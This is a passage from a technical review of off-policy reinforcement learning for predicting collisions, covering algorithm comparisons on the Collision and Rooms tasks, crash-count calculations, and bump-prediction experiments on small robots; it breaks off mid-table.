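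With the smaller adjustment, less information about the crash reaches state 5 directly, and the rest has to arrive by bootstrapping over later episodes. In effect, these methods reduce λ wherever the policies differ. On the last four states of the track, a λ of 1 works like a λ of 0.5, and the user can't compensate because 1 is the highest setting.

### Eleven algorithms on the same drives

Ghiassian and Sutton gave each of the 50 runs a new random set of features. They tried 19 step sizes, 12 values of λ, and a range of values for any other settings an algorithm had, for a total of about 20,000 combinations of algorithm and settings. Earlier comparisons had often reported only each algorithm's best settings, which shows little about how hard those settings are to find.

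The researchers measured the difference between the estimates and the true values at every step and averaged it over all 20,000 steps. A low average error requires both fast learning and accurate final estimates. With all weights at 0, the reported error is about 0.7, which matches the square root of the mean squared error. An error of 0.1 thus means the estimates are typically off by about 0.1, on true values that range from 0.48 to 1.

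| Algorithms | Error at the best settings | Error without traces (λ = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphatic TD(λ), Emphatic TD(λ, β) | about 0.1 | about 0.15 |
| Off-policy TD(λ), GTD, GTD2, HTD, TDRC | about 0.1 | about 0.32 |
| Proximal GTD2 | about 0.1 | below 0.32 |
| Vtrace, Tree Backup, ABTD | about 0.16 | about 0.32 |

Ghiassian and Sutton sorted the algorithms into three tiers. The Emphatic-TD methods were in the top tier because they did well at every value of λ and their best step size hardly changed with λ. Off-policy TD(λ) and the Gradient-TD methods were in the middle tier because they matched the emphatic methods only when λ was near 1. Vtrace, Tree Backup and ABTD were in the bottom tier because no setting brought their error down to 0.1.

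Five of the eight algorithms that tied at an error of 0.1 are the same algorithm at their best setting. Every algorithm did best with λ = 1, where the correction in GTD and TDRC disappears and the emphasis in both Emphatic-TD methods becomes 1, leaving plain Off-policy TD(1). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that emphasis improves the best achievable result on this task. It does show that emphasis makes a large difference to an algorithm that bootstraps, and that bootstrapping does not help on this problem.

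That may not carry over to a robot. An episode on the track lasts at most eight steps, so a program can trace each crash back to the start of the episode without much noise building up. Longer drives with more choices give larger products of ratios, so a program might need a lower λ to keep the noise down.

Among the Gradient-TD methods, TDRC was the easiest to use because it has only one step size to tune. Proximal GTD2 reached the lowest error in the family when run without traces, but it was more sensitive to the step size than all the others except GTD2. In some runs its error fell and then rose again.

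The error measure weights each state by how often the vehicle visits it, which is a weakness when judging collision forecasts. State 8, the state just before the crash, accounts for only about 3% of the steps, so an algorithm could score well and still be badly wrong there.

Ghiassian and Sutton tested only one task, with linear features, and wrote that the emphatic and gradient methods could well rank in the reverse order in other settings. They also noted that the product of the ratios can't exceed 16 on this track, and suggested looking for tasks where it can.

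### The ranking with larger ratios

The ranking did not hold in *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms in the Four Rooms Environment* (Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021), which applied the same eleven algorithms to a grid of 104 cells. Walls divide the grid into four rooms connected by hallways. The behaviour policy moves at random in four directions, and the program learns eight predictions in parallel, each about taking a shortest path to one of the hallways. From the far corner of a room, such a path can have two steps with a ratio of 2 and six with a ratio of 4, so the product of the ratios is 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

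In a harder version, High Variance Rooms, the behaviour policy strongly prefers one direction in four of the cells and takes each of the other directions only 1% of the time. This can raise one of the ratios from 4 to 100, and the product to 409,600. Both experiments had 50 runs of 50,000 steps.

| | Collision | Rooms | High Variance Rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest product of ratios | 16 | 16,384 | 409,600 |
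| Emphatic TD(λ) | 0.1 | slightly above 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Emphatic TD(λ, β) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Off-policy TD(λ), GTD, HTD, TDRC | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GTD2, Proximal GTD2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | above 0.23 |
| Vtrace, Tree Backup, ABTD | 0.16 | above 0.14 | 0.2 |

Errors can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the tasks have different values to predict. The algorithms in the bottom tier on the Collision task moved to the top tier on High Variance Rooms, while Emphatic TD(λ) went from first to last. Its follow-on trace multiplies the ratios, so large ratios harmed its performance most. Emphatic TD(λ, β) limits the trace's growth, which made no difference on the Collision task but helped a great deal on High Variance Rooms.

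Ghiassian and Sutton calculated, however, that Emphatic TD(λ) without traces would reach a more accurate solution than Off-policy TD on both Rooms tasks, given small enough steps and enough time. They recommended Tree Backup, Vtrace or ABTD where practitioners expect high variance, and Emphatic TD(λ) otherwise.

High variance is probably normal when predicting collisions. The behaviour policy on the track crashes in one episode out of 16, and a real car would have to crash far less often. If the policy went forward only one time in ten in each of the last four states, one episode in 10,000 would end in a crash, and the product of the ratios for that episode would be 10,000. When the target policy is certain to go forward, this product is always the inverse of the crash probability, so rarer crashes get larger weights. In this example, a crash would raise Off-policy TD(1)'s estimate for state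 5 by 7,290 times the step size, compared with 7.29 times for Vtrace. The follow-up evidence favours an algorithm from the bottom tier of the Collision task for a cautious vehicle.

The journal article *Off-Policy Prediction Learning*, which appeared in volume 36 of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2025, proposes a way to speed up Emphatic TD(λ), which Ghiassian describes in more detail in his thesis. The *Step-size Ratchet* starts with a large step size and reduces it only when an update threatens to overshoot:

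α ← min(α, κ / (z · x))

Here κ is the fraction of the distance to the new information that an update may cover, not counting the current ratio. A softer version lets the step size partly recover after each reduction. On the Collision task, neither version improved on a constant step size. On both Rooms tasks, the softer version learned faster than Emphatic TD(λ) with a constant step size or with Adam, a common method for adjusting step sizes in neural networks. The best κ was about a quarter on all three tasks, which suggests κ may be easy to set.

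Ghiassian notes that a step size that mostly shrinks is poorly suited to changing surroundings. A robot has this problem when someone moves a wall. He also concludes that no single algorithm was best on all the tasks, although those that adjust λ during learning seemed the most robust. Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues extended the comparison to real robots in *Prediction in Intelligence*.

### Neural networks

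All these experiments used fixed features and a linear estimate. A robot with a camera normally needs a neural network, which learns its own features. The guarantees for Gradient-TD and Emphatic-TD do not automatically extend to neural networks. Most reinforcement learning with neural networks still uses semi-gradient updates, even though they can diverge.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) extended Gradient-TD methods with traces to neural networks, using a second network in place of the second list of weights. They built the method into PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies, and tested it on four simulated walking and running robots. The new version clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on two and performed about the same on the others. A second algorithm, QRC(λ), learns from each step as it happens and keeps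 no replay buffer. It outperformed StreamQ, a recent semi-gradient method of the same kind, on all five games in a set of simplified Atari games.

These results support gradient corrections in general, but they don't test the main difficulty in the Rooms tasks. Elelimy and colleagues derived versions with importance sampling ratios but kept the data for PPO on-policy, because the ratios can add enough variance to hurt performance. QRC(λ) learns off-policy without ratios by resetting its traces whenever the program takes an action other than the one with the highest current value estimate. Turning away on the Collision task has the same effect on the trace.

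The theory is also incomplete. Elelimy and colleagues note that nobody has proved their preferred corrections converge with nonlinear estimates such as neural networks. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) studies the one-step version of the correction in a two-layer network and mentions no earlier convergence analysis that covers neural networks.

More recent experiments suggest that step sizes may matter as much as the choice between gradient and semi-gradient updates. Methods such as Adam give each weight in a network its own step size and change it constantly. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that programs usually combine these methods with traces incorrectly, applying the current step size to the whole trace, including the parts that come from earlier states. To match the update it would make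 if it could wait for the later outcomes, a program must add each state's contribution to the trace using the step size from the time of the visit.

Adam can't do this exactly, because its step sizes depend on errors the program has not yet computed. Elelimy and White therefore designed a replacement that sets each weight's step size according to how strongly the weight affects the prediction. With this replacement, the semi-gradient version did as well as the gradient version or better on seven simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs each, and about equally well on the five simplified Atari games. Elelimy and White suggest that the better step sizes may have closed the gap found in the 2025 experiments.

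Neither set of experiments involved a fixed target policy and large ratios, which a forecast about always driving forward would require. A comparison as thorough as the one on the Collision task would also take a lot of computation with neural networks. Ghiassian and Sutton estimated in 2021 that testing ten algorithms on Atari games, with 100 settings each and 30 runs per setting, would take 30,000 times the computing power used to train the original Atari-playing network of 2015. In his thesis, Ghiassian suggested that a more realistic next step would be classic small control problems such as Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

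## How many collisions off-policy learning can save

A cautious vehicle crashes less often than a reckless one, so its data contain fewer collisions for the same amount of driving. But driving cautiously saves collisions only if the vehicle learns as much from the resulting data. The Collision task is simple enough to check this by hand.

### Counting the crashes

The rules of the task determine the expected number of crashes in the data, which Ghiassian and Sutton do not report. A drive takes 2.5 steps on average to reach state 5 from its starting state. From there the target policy always takes four more steps and crashes. The behaviour policy takes 1.875 more steps on average, because it usually turns away early.

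| | Behaviour policy | Target policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average steps per episode | 4.375 | 6.5 |
| Episodes in 20,000 steps | 4,571 | 3,077 |
| Share of episodes that end in a crash | 1 in 16 | all |
| Crashes in 20,000 steps | 286 | 3,077 |

A vehicle that learned on-policy about always going forward would therefore crash about eleven times as often per step. This figure is only a calculation, since Ghiassian and Sutton ran no on-policy learner for comparison. It also assumes that an on-policy learner would need all 20,000 steps, which is far from true.

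### Fewer crashes per step, but more per answer

Suppose a program estimates the value of state 5 by averaging whole returns, each multiplied by its importance sampling ratios. As before, a crash counts as 11.66 and a turn as 0, so the average varies a lot. The program needs about 1,500 visits to state 5, about 94 of them ending in a crash, to bring the average's standard error (the typical size of its error) down to 10% of the true value.

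A vehicle that follows the target policy needs only one drive and one crash to get the exact answer, 0.729, because nothing on the track is random when the vehicle always goes forward. In this example, the cautious vehicle crashes far less often per step but has 94 times as many crashes by the time it has an answer, and its answer is less accurate.

The program can remove this disadvantage by dividing the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of visits. Drives that turned away have a weight of 0 and add nothing to either sum, so the first crash gives an estimate of 11.66 / 16 = 0.729, which is the exact value. Before that crash, both sums are 0 and the program has no estimate.

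Using temporal-difference errors also avoids most of the loss. Once the estimates are correct, an algorithm that multiplies the whole error by the ratio stops changing them on this track. Graves and Ghiassian explain this as a *control variate*, a standard way to reduce noise. The program subtracts a quantity that fluctuates together with the noisy one and adds back its known average. Here the subtracted quantity is the ratio times the old estimate, and its average is the old estimate. Graves and Ghiassian expect the noise to cancel best when the estimates are fairly accurate. At the start, all estimates are 0, so there is nothing to subtract and a crash still causes a large jump.

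With either method, the off-policy learner needs at least one crash, the same minimum as the on-policy learner. The on-policy vehicle would have 3,077 crashes in 20,000 steps only because it kept driving into the obstacle after it had learned to predict the collision. In practice both learners need more than one crash, because states share features and small step sizes spread the learning over many updates. A program that stores its crashes can learn from fewer of them by training on each one repeatedly.

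### The floor at the last step

Real collisions are less predictable than those on the track. Suppose that going forward from the last state causes a crash with probability p, perhaps because the car in front sometimes moves off in time. A program that sees n such moves and counts the crashes has a relative standard error of √((1 − p) / (pn)). To bring this down to e, it needs

n = (1 − p) / (p e²) forward moves, of which (1 − p) / e² end in a crash.

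For a relative error of 10%, this gives:

| Chance of a crash, p | Forward moves needed | Crashes among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 99 |

The behaviour policy doesn't change how many crashes the vehicle must have, though a more cautious policy spreads them over a longer period. When p is 0.2, if the policy goes forward from the last state only half the time, the vehicle has to visit that state 800 times instead of 400, but it still crashes 80 times.

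The number of crashes needed depends mainly on how accurate the estimate has to be. If an error of 50% is acceptable, three or four crashes are enough for p = 0.2. Outside knowledge can also lower the number. For example, an on-policy or off-policy learner that treats ten similar walls as one can pool its crashes across all of them.

### Savings before the last step

Bootstrapping reduces the number of crashes needed to evaluate the states before the last one. Suppose a car can reach the same last state from 100 different parking positions, and the target policy always drives on. If the program uses whole drives to evaluate each position separately, it needs 80 crashes per position, or 8,000 in total. With bootstrapping, it can measure the last step once, using 80 crashes, and apply the result to all 100 positions.

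Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out when this kind of pooling helps in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. Their example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Few visitors click through and few of those buy, so a separate count of sales for each version is very noisy. Temporal-difference learning uses all the visitors who reached the checkout to estimate the chance of a sale there, so only the click rate has to be estimated separately for each version.

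Cheikhi and Russo proved that, with plenty of data, the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors depends on how many of the drives through later states also passed through the state being valued. In a simulated problem with 120 steps and five states at each step, temporal-difference learning reduced the mean squared error about five-fold, and up to a hundred-fold when estimating the difference in value between two starting states. The two methods gave identical estimates when drives from different starting points had no states in common before the end.

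The same reasoning shows why the Collision task offers little room for improvement. Suppose a learner predicts the behaviour policy's own crash risk, with a separate estimate for each state. Only a quarter of the drives start in state 1, so bootstrapping, which also uses the other drives, cuts the mean squared error there to a quarter of what plain averaging gives. But every drive passes through state 4, and from there on the two methods give the same estimates.

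Cheikhi and Russo also warn that too detailed a description of the state can eliminate the benefit. If the description of the last half metre includes which parking position the car came from, the program has 100 separate last states and can't pool crashes across them. But the pooled estimate will be wrong if the description leaves out something that matters, such as the car's speed.

On-policy learners can bootstrap too, so none of this is specific to off-policy learning. Off-policy learning starts to save collisions once the program has measured the last step. Suppose the program still needs 10,000 drives to learn how the car moves through the earlier states. An on-policy car has to finish each drive as the target policy would, which causes about 2,000 more crashes at p = 0.2, but an off-policy car can avoid them by turning away at the last state every time.

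### Less data does not always mean fewer crashes

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) compares how much data two methods need to predict rare events, such as a self-driving car crash, under a single fixed policy. One method averages whole outcomes, and the other is a batch form of temporal-difference learning. In the paper's test problems, a random process moves between neighbouring states in a row of n states. The data needed to average whole outcomes can grow exponentially with n, while the paper proves that the number of observed steps the temporal-difference method needs grows no faster than n³.

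The proof requires the data to include every state often enough. It also requires a chain of reasonably likely steps to connect the states, including the last step into the rare outcome, here a collision. If that last step is very unlikely, the guarantee doesn't apply, which is consistent with the floor on crashes.

A cautious driver's data would usually fail the condition on visits, because the driver is rarely near a wall. Cheng and Weare tested this by drawing the starting states from the process's natural distribution instead of choosing them evenly. The error then grew exponentially with the number of states. With 80 states and about five million observed steps, the method usually couldn't produce an estimate.

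Even with evenly chosen states, the data contain many rare outcomes. In the version with 20 states, Cheng and Weare used 80,000 observed steps. About 4,400 of these start next to the end that represents the rare event, and more than a quarter of those reach it. If that end were a wall, the data would contain more than 1,000 collisions. Their result is a large saving in driving time, but it gives no reason to expect few crashes.

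### Deciding that an action is unsafe

A vehicle may often need to know only which actions to avoid, and learning this can take far fewer crashes than learning how likely a crash is. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, studied how many times a learner has to try unsafe actions before identifying them all. They call this number the *exposure*, and it includes tries that ended well.

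If the designer tolerates no risk, the learner can drop an action the first time it causes damage. An action that causes damage with probability μ takes 1/μ tries on average to cause its first crash. That is five tries for μ = 0.2 and 1,000 for μ = 0.001, with exactly one crash in either case. By comparison, measuring a probability of 0.2 to within 10% takes 80 crashes. The learner never discards a safe action, because a safe action never causes damage.

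The number of crashes rises quickly when the designer tolerates some risk, since a single crash no longer proves anything. Castellano and colleagues then use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which updates the evidence after every try and rejects the action once the evidence is strong enough. The expected number of tries for an unsafe action is at most

1 + log(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε)

Here μ is now the highest risk the designer accepts, and α is the accepted chance of rejecting a safe action, meaning one whose risk is at least ε below μ. The kl term measures how different the risk levels μ and μ − ε look in the data. With a limit of 10%, a gap ε of 5 percentage points and α = 0.05, the bound is about 146 tries, or about 15 crashes for an action right at the limit. With a gap of one percentage point, the bound rises to about 5,000 tries and 500 crashes. A wider gap means fewer crashes, but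 the vehicle may then give up more acceptable actions.

Castellano and colleagues extended the zero-risk version to sequences of actions, where an action also counts as unsafe if it can lead to a state with no safe way out. On the Collision task, the only unsafe action is going forward from state 8, because a vehicle in any earlier state can still turn away later. One crash is therefore enough to identify every safe policy on the track.

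Larger problems can take many more collisions to learn. The upper bound on exposure grows with the number of state-action combinations and with the delay between an unsafe action and the damage it causes. It also grows as the rarest transition becomes rarer. Castellano and colleagues say that a learner with no model of its surroundings cannot avoid unsafe events during training.

"Learning to predict collisions from off-policy data" tested its method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The program divided the robot's position, heading and actions into 28,224 combinations, and the paper shows its map of unsafe states after two million training episodes. A second program then used the map to learn to reach a goal, and it succeeded in all 100 test drives at every reported stage. An ordinary learner without the map still failed about half the time after 50,000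 episodes. This comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to learn the map, and the paper does not report how many of them ended in a collision.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Castellano and colleagues showed how many tries are sufficient. Other researchers have proved how many are necessary. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, consider a learner that must rule out every action whose average cost exceeds a known limit. If we count a crash as a cost of 1, the average cost is the chance of a crash. They constructed problems in which any reliable method needs a number of tries proportional to

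1 / (risk − limit)²

If the limit on risk is 10%, ruling out an action with an 11% risk takes a hundred times as many tries as ruling out one with a 20% risk. If the action is harmless in itself but sometimes leads to a state with no safe way out, the number of tries has to be divided by the chance of reaching that state. For example, if a manoeuvre is dangerous only because it leaves the car on ice one time in 50, someone has to try it about 50 times for every visit to the ice.

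*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a similar bound for learners that can sample any action in any state. It shows that, in the hardest cases, halving the safety margin quadruples the number of samples needed to find a policy that is exactly safe. A learner restricted to data from someone else's driving has less choice, so it can't expect to do better. The bound applies to the total number of samples, most of which need not be crashes.

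### Where real savings come from

Off-policy learning can use each crash for more estimates, but it can't reduce the number of crashes needed to measure one dangerous step. A single crash can inform the estimates for every state that leads to it, and for many target policies, as long as each would take the action that caused the crash. Suppose a robot learns about 20 ways of approaching a wall, which all end with the same last step at p = 0.2. Learning about them separately and on-policy would take 20 × 80 = 1,600 crashes, but with shared data it would take 80. This is the same kind of saving as in the Horde experiment, where eight learners shared the data from one robot's random movements.

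The vehicle also doesn't have to repeat crashes it can already predict. Once it has a good estimate of the collision risk from driving on, it can turn away every time and in principle keep that estimate, whereas an on-policy estimate would become less accurate. This saving grows over the vehicle's lifetime and accounts for most of the difference between 286 and 3,077 crashes on the Collision task.

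Finally, a car can learn from other vehicles' crashes. Graves and Ghiassian list several sources of data for an off-policy learner, including its earlier policies, human demonstrations and controllers that do not learn. If 1,000 similar cars pool their data, the 80 crashes average fewer than one for every ten cars. The collisions still happen, but a new car can start with what was learned from them. This works only if the cars respond alike and the records include what each driver did.

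### Actions that nobody has tried

None of this helps with an action that is missing from the data, because the coverage condition fails. If a car has always braked in state 8, its records are equally consistent with any crash risk from 0 to 1 for driving on, and more of the same data will not change that. A neural network will still produce an estimate for the untried action, but only by extrapolation.

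Trying the action without a crash gives some information about its risk. If the risk were 3/n per try, the chance of n safe tries in a row would be about 5%, so n safe tries give 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3/n. After 300 safe tries, the risk could still be 1%, which is far too high for a manoeuvre that a car makes every day. The tries must also take place under the conditions in which the car will later drive.

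In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, Jiang and Xie (2025) note that engineers often add a little randomness to systems that make one-step decisions, so that the data remain useful for evaluating other policies. A car could do the same, but in the last state before a wall, every random move forward risks a collision.

### Long drives and large weights

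Even complete coverage can be useless over many decisions. Suppose the target policy always goes forward and makes 30 decisions, which takes three seconds at ten decisions a second. If the behaviour policy goes forward 90% of the time, the product of the ratios for a drive that matches throughout is 1/0.9³⁰, or about 24. If it goes forward half the time, the product is 2³⁰, or about a billion. These figures are also the average number of drives needed to get one matching drive.

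The variance of such weights quickly becomes hard to measure as the number of steps grows. In a worked example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a variance of 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. Estimates from 100,000 simulated episodes were lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance rises steeply. The episodes with the largest weights were so rare that the simulation never produced them. A developer who checked only the observed weights would have concluded that the variance was falling.

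A common way to reduce the variance is to weight each reward only by the ratios of the actions that came before it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this does not always work. The method can't help in the Collision task, where the only reward comes after all the actions.

Jiang and Xie show that the growth is sometimes avoidable. Their example has a single state and two actions, and the behaviour policy chooses at random. Reweighting whole sequences of actions needs exponentially more data as the sequences get longer, even though a modest dataset is enough to learn what both actions do. Learning a value function avoids this because it needs data covering the individual states and actions that the target policy would encounter, not whole sequences.

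The benefit for a vehicle depends on whether it can reach dangerous states in more than one way. Many different manoeuvres can leave a car half a metre behind another car, and a value function can learn from all of them. On a longer version of the collision track, going forward is the only way to reach the wall. A policy that goes forward half the time would reach the last of 30 decisions on about one drive in 540 million, whichever algorithm processed the data. Engineers could start some drives close to the wall instead, but half of those started at the last decision would end in a crash.

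## Bump prediction on small robots and the collisions spent on testing it

A small, slow robot can bump into walls repeatedly without much damage. Researchers at the University of Alberta have used such robots to show that a program can learn to predict collisions off-policy from real sensors. In the largest of these studies, they drove a robot towards obstacles 4,500 times just to check the predictions.

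### Bumper predictions on the iRobot Create

In his doctoral thesis, *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, White (2015) used an iRobot Create, a small two-wheeled robot with a top speed of half a metre per second. The target policy always drove forward. The signal was 1 when the front bumper closed, and the discount was 0.8 at two steps a second, so the prediction covered about the next 2.5 seconds. The behaviour policy drove forward 60% of the time and backward 40%, always facing the wall. Forward steps therefore had an importance sampling ratio of 1.67, and backward steps had a ratio of 0.

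The Create has no sensor that measures the distance to a wall in front of it. White compensated by giving the program its previous prediction as an input, along with the last action and the state of the bumper. If the previous prediction was high and the robot had just reversed, the wall was near but getting further away.

The program learned from about three minutes of driving, or 360 steps. White then switched learning off, steered the robot by remote control for two minutes and watched the prediction. The prediction rose as the robot approached the wall and fell as the robot backed away, even when he broke off an approach halfway. He judged the prediction by whether it behaved as a person would expect and gave no error figures.

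In another experiment, the Create learned three predictions at once, for contact on the left bumper, the right bumper and both together. This time a person drove the robot during training, so the behaviour policy's probabilities were unknown, and White set them all to 1. The program still learned only from forward steps, but it could not correct for how often the driver chose to go forward in each situation. White acknowledged that this biases the result. He again judged the predictions by eye and found them largely correct, though they did not quite drop to zero when the robot faced away from the wall, which it had never done in training.

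### Measuring progress without running each policy

A *test excursion* is a direct way to check predictions when there are thousands of them, too many to check by watching the robot. The robot stops learning, follows the target policy for a while and records what happens. White, Modayil and Sutton (2018), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, did this with 795 predictions about five target policies. Every five seconds on average, their robot interrupted learning for a five-second test, then spent two seconds returning to the middle of its pen. Testing took up half of the 7.3-hour experiment.

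The amount of testing needed grows with the number of policies and with how far ahead the predictions look. In a further experiment, White and his co-authors had the robot learn about 1,000 policies in seven hours. They estimated that a proper test of the longest predictions would take more than 30 seconds. Testing each policy once for that long would have taken over eight hours.

They avoided the tests by estimating the projected Bellman error, the measure of inconsistency that Gradient-TD methods reduce. White's thesis develops the estimate under the name RUPEE:

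RUPEE = √| u · m |

Here m is a running average of δz, the error multiplied by the eligibility trace, and u is a second list of weights, learned as in Gradient-TD methods. If the predictions still err in a consistent direction, m and u both stay away from zero. If the errors cancel out, m shrinks and so does the error estimate. The program can update this estimate at every step from whatever the robot is doing.

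White compared RUPEE with the error measured on test excursions for 245 predictions on the Critterbot, the sturdy robot from the Horde experiments. Both fell in a similar way, and both jumped when he reversed the sign of every learned weight halfway through. He then used RUPEE to track 2,500 predictions about 300 policies over six hours, without any test excursions.

RUPEE can be seriously misleading for collisions, though. White points out that the projected Bellman error, which RUPEE estimates, ignores states that the behaviour policy never visits and can be zero even when the predictions are inaccurate. A robot that never goes near a wall could therefore have a low RUPEE even though its collision predictions are useless.

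White also let prediction errors influence where a Create robot drove. The robot had a camera and learned to predict the time until a bump if it drove forward and the battery current if it rotated. When one prediction was unexpectedly wrong, the robot followed that prediction's target policy to gather more data. After White placed a five-pound load on the robot, the battery-current prediction failed, and the robot spun on the spot until the prediction recovered. If the bump prediction had failed instead, the same rule would have sent the robot forward until it hit something.

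### From camera pixels to a bump forecast

Rafiee and colleagues did the most thorough study of bump prediction on a real robot. A Kobuki robot wandered in a wooden pen while a program learned to predict how soon the robot would bump into something if it went forward. The signal was 1 when either bump sensor was on. With a discount of 0.97 at ten steps a second, the prediction covered about the next three seconds.

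The program's input was only 50 pixels, chosen at random from the robot's camera image, with no information about which pixels mattered or what a wall looks like. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, making 150 numbers in total. *Tile coding* turned these numbers into binary features. It divides each number's range into four intervals and gives each interval a feature that is 1 when the number falls inside it. It does this eight times for each number, shifting the boundaries each time. The full list had 9,600 features, of which about 1,200 were 1 at any moment, and the prediction was the sum of their weights.

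The behaviour policy went forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise turned left, so the ratio was 1.11 for a forward step and 0 for a turn. All learning took place afterwards on recorded data, which let Rafiee and her co-authors try every algorithm on the same drives.

In a simulation, researchers can calculate the correct predictions and compare. On a robot they have to measure them. The procedure, which Rafiee (2018), in her master's thesis *Predictive Knowledge in Robots*, describes in more detail, had three phases:

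1. The robot followed its behaviour policy and recorded data for learning. At each step there was a 1% chance that this phase would end.
2. The robot drove forward for 100 steps, or ten seconds. The program stored the camera's view at the start and the discounted return that followed.
3. The robot went back to its behaviour policy for 100 to 200 steps, so that the next batch of learning data would not always begin at a wall.

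Rafiee chose 100 steps to give the robot enough time to bump into something. A later contact would have added less than 0.05 to the return, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048. Each of the 30 runs contained 150 of these excursions, and collecting all the runs took about 60 hours. On average, only 100 of every 350 steps produced data for learning.

Without eligibility traces, the algorithms all ended with similar errors. GTD(0), the one-step version of the Gradient-TD method described earlier, was slightly more accurate and learned faster. Emphatic TD(0, β) also did well. Ordinary temporal-difference learning was among the least sensitive to the step size but ended with a somewhat higher error. With long traces (λ = 0.95), GTD and ABTD did best in Rafiee's thesis, and ABTD learned faster than GTD. She wrote that it would take more runs to show that the differences were significant, so the ranking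 is weak evidence for choosing an algorithm.

The experiment is much better evidence that a program can learn off-policy, from a few dozen raw pixels and a linear estimate, roughly how close a robot is to bumping into something. The bump sensor supplied the only labels. *Two geometric input transformation methods for fast online reinforcement learning with neural nets* (Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues, 2018) also used a Kobuki bump task, to test ways of preparing inputs for neural networks.

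### Why the emphatic methods led on a motor but not in the pen

Rafiee and her co-authors ran the same algorithms on a simpler robot made of two Dynamixel motors. One motor swept back and forth through about 90 degrees, and the program predicted how soon that motor would reach a particular angle. The behaviour policy moved in the target policy's direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. They again did 30 runs, each of 20,000 steps.

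Without traces, the Emphatic-TD methods learned faster and reached a substantially lower error than the other methods on this task. Emphatic TD(λ) reached the same error at every value of λ, while Off-policy TD(λ) needed traces to do well.

Both behaviour policies departed from their target policies on 10% of steps, so the ratios were the same. Rafiee and colleagues attribute the different rankings to the time each task takes. Crossing the pen takes longer than one sweep of the motor, so a turn is more likely to interrupt it. They conclude that emphatic methods do better when the behaviour is close to on-policy, and Gradient-TD methods do better when it is more random.

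The discount probably contributed too. Each matching step multiplies the emphatic methods' follow-on trace by γρ and adds 1. On the motor, γρ is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, so the trace grows from 1 to 31 after 30 matching steps. On the Kobuki, γρ is 0.97 × 1.11 = 1.08, and the trace reaches about 118. This fits the finding that Emphatic TD(0) needed much smaller step sizes in the pen. But the two tasks also differed in their sensors and in the number of features (64 for the motor), so the experiments can't isolate one cause.

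### The price of a correct answer

The 30 runs of 150 excursions add up to 4,500 drives straight ahead in a closed pen, or 12.5 hours of driving at obstacles. The researchers intended each drive to last until contact but did not report how many did. The program did not learn from any of these drives. Off-policy learning is supposed to let a robot learn about a dangerous policy without following it, but here the robot followed that policy thousands of times to test whether the learning had worked.

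Rafiee and her co-authors stored the outcomes of the drives and reused them to score every algorithm at every setting, including several hundred combinations of settings for Emphatic TD(λ, β) alone. Another algorithm could be scored on the same data without any more bumps, but a new target policy or a new pen would require new drives.

Testing on a road would be even harder, because traffic is less predictable than a pen with fixed walls. One drive in the pen gives nearly the exact answer for its starting point, but one drive in traffic shows only one of the possible outcomes. Checking a crash risk independently would take as many crashes as measuring it did, so the 80 calculated earlier for a risk of 0.2 would become 160. Rafiee and colleagues suggest evaluating learned policies from the behaviour policy's own data. That would avoid the extra drives, but the evaluation would then depend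 on the same few collisions as the learning. Simulated test drives avoid real collisions, but their results are only reliable if the simulator is accurate.

The Kobuki study doesn't show that off-policy learning reduces the collisions needed for learning. It had no on-policy learner for comparison and did not report the number of bumps in the learning data. Its behaviour policy was also not cautious, since it went forward nine times out of ten whatever the camera showed and nothing made it brake. A careful driver would differ much more from the target policy. Rafiee lists as a limitation that her thesis covers only behaviour policies similar to their target policies, and she calls for tests where the two differ much more and the importance sampling ratios are large.

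The test drives could have supplied part of the missing comparison. Each one paired a camera view with the outcome of driving forward, which is the data an on-policy learner needs. The researchers could have trained a program on some of these pairs, tested it on the rest and compared the number of bumps in each method's training data.

### Did the robot turn away?

In the Kobuki study, the robot turned left at random with a fixed probability, and the program learned only after all the driving was over, so its predictions could not have influenced the steering. Ghiassian and Sutton cite the study as a case in which the robot predicted collisions and turned away before they happened, but neither the 2019 paper nor Rafiee's thesis reports this. The Kobuki acted on what it had learned in only one task, turning on the spot to face its charging station.

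A separate demonstration probably explains the mistake. The university's Robot Learning Project, which offers software for learning experiments on the Kobuki, includes a program that "learns to avoid walls". Rafiee is one of its five programmers, and she credits the project's software in her thesis. In Albach, Dohare and colleagues' *Source code for wall_demo_example*, the program learns the same always-forward prediction with a Gradient-TD method and a discount of 0.97. The program learns while the robot drives and uses the prediction to change the robot's behaviour.

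The response is a graded form of Pavlovian control. After a bump, the robot always turns. Otherwise it chooses at random between going forward and turning, and a higher prediction makes going forward less likely. The robot also tends to repeat its last action, so that it completes a turn once it has started one. The constants in the code give these probabilities, at steps of 0.06 seconds:

| Prediction | If a collision is certain, it comes in | Chance of going forward after a forward step | Chance of going forward after a turn |
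| --- | --- | --- | --- |
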